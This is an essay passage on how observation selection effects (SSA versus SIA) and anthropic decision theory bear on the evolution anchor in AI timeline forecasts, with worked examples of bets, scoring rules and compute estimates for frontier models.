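In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to Erdil the estimate that the correction is at most about six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷. Erdil combined Robin Hanson's model of expanding civilisations with a point made by John Schulman (not the Carl Shulman who wrote with Bostrom). In Hanson's model, about one planet in 10²⁰ gives rise to such a civilisation, and evolution has to pass about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. Schulman pointed out that running many separate searches and picking the best is much less useful than running one search for much longer.

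Schulman's point can greatly reduce the correction. When a simulated planet would have become uninhabitable, engineers can let the simulation continue from the last step it completed instead of going back to the first neuron. Suppose there are six equally hard steps, and the chance of completing them all in the time the Earth had is 10⁻²⁰. If engineers started over after every failure, the correction would be 10²⁰. But each step takes about 720 times the Earth's allowance on average, so one uninterrupted run would complete all six in about 4,300 times that allowance. The correction falls from twenty orders of magnitude to fewer than four. With twelve steps it is about two orders of magnitude, and with three steps about seven.

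Six orders of magnitude is therefore a reasonable figure on this model, but not a firm limit. If one step accounts for nearly all the difficulty, a run 10²⁰ times as long is no better than 10²⁰ separate runs, and the saving disappears. On the other hand, Hanson's figure also counts planets where life never began and civilisations that never expanded, and neither failure applies to an engineer who starts with neurons.

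Erdil also argued for making no correction at all. Ahuja and Schmidt report his argument that the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed within the last 10 million years or so. Hard steps should be about 300 million years apart on average, so it is unlikely that one happened in so short a time. This is a good argument against a step that only became possible with the apes of that period. Such a step would have had about 1.1 billion years to happen, and it would have happened in the first 10 million years on only about 1% of successful planets. But the argument fails if the step had been possible for much longer, perhaps ever since animals first evolved large brains, and our ancestors were the first to take it. The hard step between clever animals and people that Shulman leaves open could be of this kind. He adds that if so little time separates us from other apes, we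 may have little warning between AI at the level of a chimpanzee and AI at the level of a person.

Some people argue that anyone who corrects for selection should also consider simulations, since most people in our situation may be simulated. If we add simulated people to SIA, all values of *p* above about 10⁻¹⁷ become almost equally credible, so most reruns could still fail.

Others reject the anchor because it gave no indication that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, would succeed so soon. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that training the language model GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At Cotra's rate, this is two seconds of evolution, so someone relying on the anchor would expect GPT-4 to be about as capable as a nematode. This is a strong reason to think transformative AI needs far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations. It does not show that 10⁴¹ is a safe upper bound,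 but it makes the exact bound less important.

The bound is uncertain for other reasons too. Cotra counted only the activity of brains, but rerunning evolution would also require simulating an environment. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that a world as detailed as the video game Minecraft would add about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible, while one critic's atom-by-atom simulation would bring the total to 10⁶⁰. Erdil derived a figure of 10⁴⁵ from the energy that the Earth receives and the least energy that a computation can physically use. Ahuja and Schmidt lowered this to about 2 × 10⁴⁰ by assuming that the Earth processes information no more efficiently than a human body does. None of these estimates includes the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

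### The bound under each assumption

The size of the correction we should expect depends on how probable we think each value of *d* is, and SSA and SIA give different probabilities. Suppose we start with equal credence in every power of ten for *d*, from 10⁻²⁰ to 1. For simplicity, suppose also that every planet with life develops nervous systems and stays habitable, so that *d* equals *p*, and that we have to start over after each failed rerun. The table gives the resulting probability that the expected computation for one success is no more than each total.

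| Assumption | 10⁴² operations | 10⁴⁴ operations | 10⁴⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, with at least 10²² living planets | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| SIA, if civilisations almost never expand | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| SIA, if civilisations usually expand and the frequency of life is unknown | 6% | 18% | 35% |

The first row is just the starting assumption, because under SSA our existence does not favour any of these values of *d* over another. If your credence were spread down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the universe were large enough, the last figure in that row would be 0.6% instead of 30%. You could then treat evolution's total as an upper bound only with other evidence, and the independent evolution of clever animals such as octopuses and crows provides that evidence for only part of the route.

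Under SIA, the anchor is almost unchanged if civilisations rarely expand, with a 90% chance that the correction is less than a factor of ten. If they usually expand, someone who accepts SIA is nearly as uncertain as someone who accepts SSA.

Even the largest of these differences would have changed Cotra's forecast only modestly. If she had decided that a rerun of evolution was hopeless and moved the 10% she gave the evolution anchor to transformative AI not arriving this century, her probability for 2100 would have fallen from about 78% to no less than 68%. Her median date would have moved much less, because 10⁴¹ operations was almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could afford in 2020. The correction would have mattered far more to someone whose only reason for expecting AI was that evolution had produced intelligence.

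### The record of the forecast

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds the method of Cotra's report largely vindicated but its date about twenty years too late. Growth in computation did drive progress in AI, as she had assumed. Her largest mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. When another reviewer put updated growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave 2030 as the date for AI as capable as people.

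The evolution anchor contributed almost nothing to this error. According to the same review, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. If we keep only the anchor for a model about the size of a human brain, trained on tasks that take hours to days, the forecast hardly changes. A few weeks spent studying algorithmic progress would have improved the forecast more than years spent choosing between SSA and SIA.

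### What frontier models cost and can do

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is fifty seconds of evolution at Cotra's rate. Newer models have not necessarily used more. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quoted a statement by the AI company Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ operations. A reply pointed out that the strongest of the year's models could still have used more.

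To reach 10⁴¹, developers would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much computation as Grok 4 used. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace somehow continued, developers would reach 10⁴¹ in about 20 years, and a correction of six orders of magnitude would add nearly nine more. But these dates matter only if no method that needs less computation works, and such methods have already produced a great deal.

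Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. They also describe a test in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard the organisation sets for an employee.

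### Why built systems displace the inference

Evolution is relevant to whether engineers can build a machine that writes software because it is evidence of how hard the problem is. Once engineers have built such a machine and we know what resources that took, we have measured the difficulty directly, and *p* adds no further information. Moravec's comparison with flight illustrates this. An aircraft designer today doesn't need to argue from birds, and discovering that flying animals are extremely rare in the universe would make no difference.

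We learn much less about *p* from the success of AI. People build language models and wrote the text they learn from, so if our evolution involved extraordinary luck, the models depend on its results. Their abilities show that engineers do not need to repeat that luck, but we cannot conclude from them that it never occurred.

The inference from evolution can therefore matter only for abilities that machines still lack. Observation selection effects could hide the most luck in abilities that no other species evolved, especially language and the abstract reasoning that depends on it. But engineers have already built machines that use language, however improbable it was for evolution to produce a species that does. GPT-3 learned to write fluent prose in 2020 with about 10²³ operations, and its successors write working software.

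Some of current models' remaining weaknesses may be in things that animals do well. Cotra's main example of an ability that may have been hard to evolve is learning a new skill from little experience. She estimates that GPT-3 trained on about a hundred human lifetimes of reading and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. If slow learning keeps them below Hong's standard, the evidence from evolution is fairly encouraging even under SSA, because crows and octopuses evolved complex learning separately.

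The choice between SSA and SIA still matters for any ability that people have but no other animal or machine has acquired. Carrying out an original project over several years might be one, if it requires more than a combination of skills that models already have. Under SSA, we can't rule out that evolution needed astronomical luck to produce such an ability, whereas under SIA we almost can, provided that expanding civilisations or simulations don't weaken the result.

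The choice of assumption has little effect on a forecast made today. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance, on engineering evidence alone, that current methods will lead to human-level AI by 2100. The choice then affects only the remaining 20%. If she is 90% confident under SIA, and 50% confident under SSA, that another method would succeed by then if current methods fail, her overall probability is 98% under SIA and 90% under SSA. With the same views about evolution but no engineering evidence, her forecasts would have been 90% and 50%. For the next ten years the difference should be smaller still, because an ability that current methods cannot supply would probably take longer than that to develop by other methods.

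## Which assumption should a forecaster adopt?

A forecaster who wants to use evolution as evidence needs a view about *p*, and experts disagree about how to form one. Joe Carlsmith leans towards SIA. He doubts that anyone will find a theory that avoids the problems of both assumptions, because anyone who answers one third in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle already favours the hypothesis with more observers. Brewer and colleagues prefer full indexical conditioning, which is closely related to SSA. Shulman and Bostrom recommend considering the results of both assumptions until someone resolves the question.

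Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, rejects the choice between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. He argues that when the number of observers is uncertain, we should work out which decision to make rather than which probabilities to assign. The right odds then depend on what the forecast is for.

### Bets in Sleeping Beauty

Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and never remembers an earlier waking. Suppose the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times and she always guesses tails. The coin lands tails about 500 times, so she is right at about two thirds of her wakings (1,000 of 1,500) and in about half of the experiments (500 of 1,000). Armstrong thinks the concept of probability doesn't determine which success rate she should use.

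A bet forces her to choose. Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys it for £*x* at every waking and adds up the results, her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

so she should pay up to 67p, as if the probability of heads were one third. If the machine settles only one bet per experiment, her expected gain is

½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = ½ − *x*

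and she should pay no more than 50p, as if it were one half.

Beauty can do both calculations on Sunday, when everyone agrees the coin is fair, and commit to the better price, so she never has to decide how confident to be when she wakes. Armstrong calls this approach anthropic decision theory. You choose the policy that does best by ordinary probabilities, taking into account that anyone who reasons exactly as you do will make the same choice. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without reference classes* similarly suggests thinking of yourself as all your copies at once.

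When the bets involve different people instead of one person's wakings, the odds depend on whom you care about. Someone who adds up everybody's gains bets at SIA's odds, and someone who averages them bets at SSA's. Averaging has its own version of the reference-class problem. If Beauty's average includes one bystander who makes no bet, the most she will pay rises from 50p to 57p. With ten bystanders it is 65p, and it approaches 67p as the number grows.

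The most Beauty will pay for a bet depends on both what she believes and whether she considers the bet she makes at her other waking, so we cannot infer her beliefs from her bets alone. The table gives her top price for each combination.

| Her credence in tails | She considers only the present bet | After tails, she considers both bets |
|---|---|---|
| One half (SSA) | 50p | 67p |
| Two thirds (SIA) | 67p | 80p |

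If she wants the largest total, the right price is 67p, and she can arrive at it with either credence. If she made the mistake of combining SIA with counting both bets, she would accept a price of 75p. At that price she loses 75p after heads and gains 50p after tails, an average loss of 12.5p per experiment.

*Anthropics* uses this result to choose between the assumptions. It favors decision theories on which you choose for all your copies, and therefore SSA with a reference class that contains only observers who share your evidence. It adds that SSA with a wider class does not give the best decisions under any standard decision theory. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects that a bookmaker can also exploit people who follow the recommended combination, by offering them bets at different times. It also argues that our beliefs here may rest on basic principles of evidence, which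 need not be judged by the results of bets.

### Scoring forecasts of evolution

Forecasters usually care more about accuracy than about bets, but the same division appears when we score their forecasts. In *Anthropics and Fermi*, Armstrong considers forecasts of whether our galaxy contains another civilisation. He uses a proper scoring rule, such as a penalty equal to the square of the error, which gives people the best expected score when they report their real probability. SIA gives the best forecasts if we add up the scores of all the observers in each universe, while SSA does if we average the scores within each universe.

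We can apply this to *p*. Suppose again that there are 10²² planets with life, and that *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10⁻¹². Every civilisation has the same evidence, follows the same rule and reports the same probability, *x*, that *p* is 0.1. Its penalty is (1 − *x*)² if *p* is 0.1 and *x*² if *p* is 10⁻¹². There are about 10²¹ civilisations in the first case and 10¹⁰ in the second, so the expected total penalty is

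½ × 10²¹ × (1 − *x*)² + ½ × 10¹⁰ × *x*²

This is smallest when the odds for *p* = 0.1 are 10¹¹ to 1, which are the odds under SIA. If each universe counts only once, the large numbers disappear from the formula and the best forecast is 50%.

| Forecast that *p* is 0.1 | Expected total penalty | Expected average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (SSA) | 1.25 × 10²⁰ | 0.25 |
| 99.999999999% (SIA) | 5 × 10⁹ | 0.5 |

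Each forecast does better when judged by its own standard. If *p* is 10⁻¹², SIA's forecast is almost completely wrong, but only ten billion civilisations make that error.

An empty universe contains no forecasts and receives no penalty, so averaging also reproduces the part of SSA that depends on whether anyone exists. With only a million planets, the best forecast gives odds of a million to one in favor of *p* = 0.1, as under SSA.

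The average should include only forecasters whose estimates would change along with ours. If it also included insects, each with a fixed score, the forecasters' share of the average would be proportional to *p*, and the best odds would again be close to SIA's. Adding up scores avoids this problem because fixed scores add the same amount whatever we forecast. Armstrong therefore suggests all the estimates linked to our own as a natural reference class for SSA.

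### Whose errors should a forecaster care about?

Caring only about Earth does not settle whether someone forecasting AI for a government can ignore other civilisations and use SSA. Armstrong shows why by giving Beauty a double, Snow White. Both women exist after tails, but only one, chosen at random, exists after heads. Suppose Beauty is selfish. If she cares only about what happens to Beauty, she ignores the cases in which Snow White exists alone, and her top price is 67p. If she cares about whichever woman exists after heads, her top price is 50p.

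A forecaster who cares only about Earth faces the same choice. Before life began, Earth's chance of producing a civilisation was 0.1 on one hypothesis and 10⁻¹² on the other. She should use SIA's odds if she wants to minimise errors made on Earth, counting histories in which Earth produced no civilisation as free of error. If she instead wants a rule that serves her civilisation regardless of where it evolved, she should use SSA's.

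Somebody who cares about the total welfare of all civilisations does get a clear answer. Other civilisations will reason as we do, so a policy that suits easy evolution benefits far more planets if evolution is easy. Armstrong thinks this removes the paradox from the presumptuous philosopher. An altruist who adds up everyone's gains should bet at enormous odds on the larger universe, because if it exists, a vast number of philosophers win the same bet.

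Averaging is harder to defend as a goal. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity survives long enough for 200 trillion people to live, and that otherwise only 200 billion ever will. Someone who wants to raise average wealth can have either £1 if humanity survives or £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. Both prizes are equally likely, but the coin can pay out when the population is small, and £1 then adds a thousand times more to the average. She therefore values the second prize about 500 times as highly. Her preference comes from dividing by population, not from a belief that extinction is likely. A forecaster who adopted SSA to minimise average error would also be dividing by population, and it is not obvious why an error on Earth should matter less because other planets have forecasters too.

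Many people who ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve want to know the truth. Carlsmith sees no problem with expecting one thing and betting as if another were true when copies of you will share the results. In a comment on *Anthropics and Fermi*, a reader points out that if you decide to bet as though a penny lands heads 99% of the time, you will still see it land heads about half the time. Armstrong replies that a decision-maker who began with an open mind about the penny would learn from the tosses. We cannot learn about our own evolution this way, because we cannot rerun it. Anthropic decision theory shows which betting odds suit which goals, but a forecaster who wants only a true belief about *p* still has to choose between SSA and SIA or divide her credence between them.

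### Combining the two assumptions

Suppose a forecaster, before she considers her own existence, gives equal probability to easy evolution and to Shulman and Bostrom's hard hypothesis, in which intelligence evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets. She gives SIA a 1% chance of being the right rule and SSA a 99% chance, and she believes the universe is large enough for someone to exist under either hypothesis.

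The simplest method is to average the two results. SSA leaves the hard hypothesis at 50% and SIA reduces it practically to zero, so her credence becomes

0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 0% = 49.5%

She could instead add the weights that each rule gives the hypotheses before rescaling them to sum to 1. Under SSA the weights are equal. Under SIA they are proportional to the number of civilisations, so if the hard hypothesis has a weight of 1, the easy one has 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The combined weights are

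- easy: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁹⁸
- hard: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1

Her credence in the hard hypothesis falls to 10⁻⁹⁹⁸, although she was 99% confident that SIA was wrong. When she averages, she rescales each rule's weights first, so SIA can never account for more than 1% of the result. If she instead adds the weights before rescaling, the rule with the larger weights determines almost all of the result, and her confidence in SIA rises from 1% to almost 100%.

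Adding the weights from SSA and SIA is no use for deciding what to believe, because the result depends on the units chosen for SIA's weights. The case for adding comes from ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which a theory gains credence if it made the evidence more probable. If SSA and SIA were rival theories about how people come to exist, your existence might be evidence about which was true. But SIA's weights can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities, and only their ratio matters. The forecaster could equally well give the easy hypothesis a weight of 1 and the hard one 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The combined weights would then be 1 and 0.99, and her credence in the hard hypothesis would be 49.7% instead of 10⁻⁹⁹⁸. Averaging gives 49.5% in both cases.

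Adding does make sense for someone who is combining goals instead of beliefs. Suppose she gives 99% of the weight to average error and 1% to total error. The two are now on the same scale, because they are equal when there is only one civilisation. If one hypothesis implies 10²¹ civilisations and the other 10¹⁰, total error dominates, and she should act at SIA's odds of about 10¹¹ to 1. But if her concern stops growing after the first million civilisations, the odds return to even, because both hypotheses imply more than a million.

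Averaging limits how confident anyone can be, as it did for the presumptuous philosopher. Some of SIA's supporters accept a similar limit. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* argues that our existence is infinitely strong evidence for infinitely many observers, but adds that a real person should allow for being mistaken about the theory.

A small weight on SIA can still matter if the forecaster starts out pessimistic. If she spreads her credence evenly over the powers of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, a 1% weight on SIA can raise her probability that *p* is above one in a thousand from 0.3% to 1.3%.

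There is no agreed way to weight the assumptions, and a forecaster should consider more views than the labels SSA and SIA distinguish. Under SSA with all animals in the reference class, our existence favours easy evolution about as strongly as it does under SIA. If she gives 50% to SSA with only intelligent beings in the class, 20% to SSA with all animals and 30% to SIA, her credence in the hard hypothesis should be 25%, not the 35% she would get by treating both versions of SSA as neutral.

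### A procedure for forecasters

The forecaster should first state which assumption she is using, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. If she uses SSA, she should give the reference class and the size of the universe she assumes. If she uses SIA, she should say whether she assumes civilisations expand and whether she counts simulated people. These choices can matter as much as the choice between SSA and SIA.

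She should then report her probabilities for *p*, and for the event she is forecasting, under both assumptions. A single blended figure hides the disagreement and prevents readers from applying their own weights. In the earlier example, the forecaster was 80% confident in current methods, and her probability of human-level AI by 2100 was 98% under SIA and 90% under SSA. Equal weights give 94%, and other weights change that by at most four points, so further work on the theory would be a poor use of her time.

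She should put most of her effort into evidence that shifts her credence in the same direction under both assumptions. This includes abilities that evolved more than once, biological research on how particular transitions happened, and above all the performance of AI systems. Suppose she starts with even odds between *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 10⁻¹², and biologists find evidence that favours the first by 20 to 1. Her credence in *p* = 0.1 rises from 50% to 95% under SSA and stays close to 100% under SIA, so the gap nearly closes. If the evidence instead favours *p* = 10⁻¹² by 20 to 1, her credence in *p* = 0.1 falls to 5% under SSA and hardly moves under SIA. Biological evidence can therefore widen the disagreement, but evidence about what engineers can build makes *p* less important whatever it shows.

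Finally, she should count the selection effect only once. Brewer and colleagues stress that SSA takes the reasoner's existence as given, so the prior must already include any evidence from that existence. A forecaster who borrows a biologist's estimate of *p* should therefore check whether the biologist has already used the fact that intelligence evolved here. If so, applying SIA to the estimate counts that fact twice, and can turn odds of 10¹¹ to 1 into 10²² to 1. She would make the same error if she adopted SIA's credences and then multiplied the stakes by the number of civilisations that share her decision, as Beauty does when she pays more than 67p.

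A forecaster can also count the selection effect twice in the pessimistic direction. She might raise the evolution anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ operations to allow for reruns of evolution that fail, and then also move probability from the anchor to "no AI this century" because Earth may have been lucky. If both changes account for the same failures, she should make only one of them.
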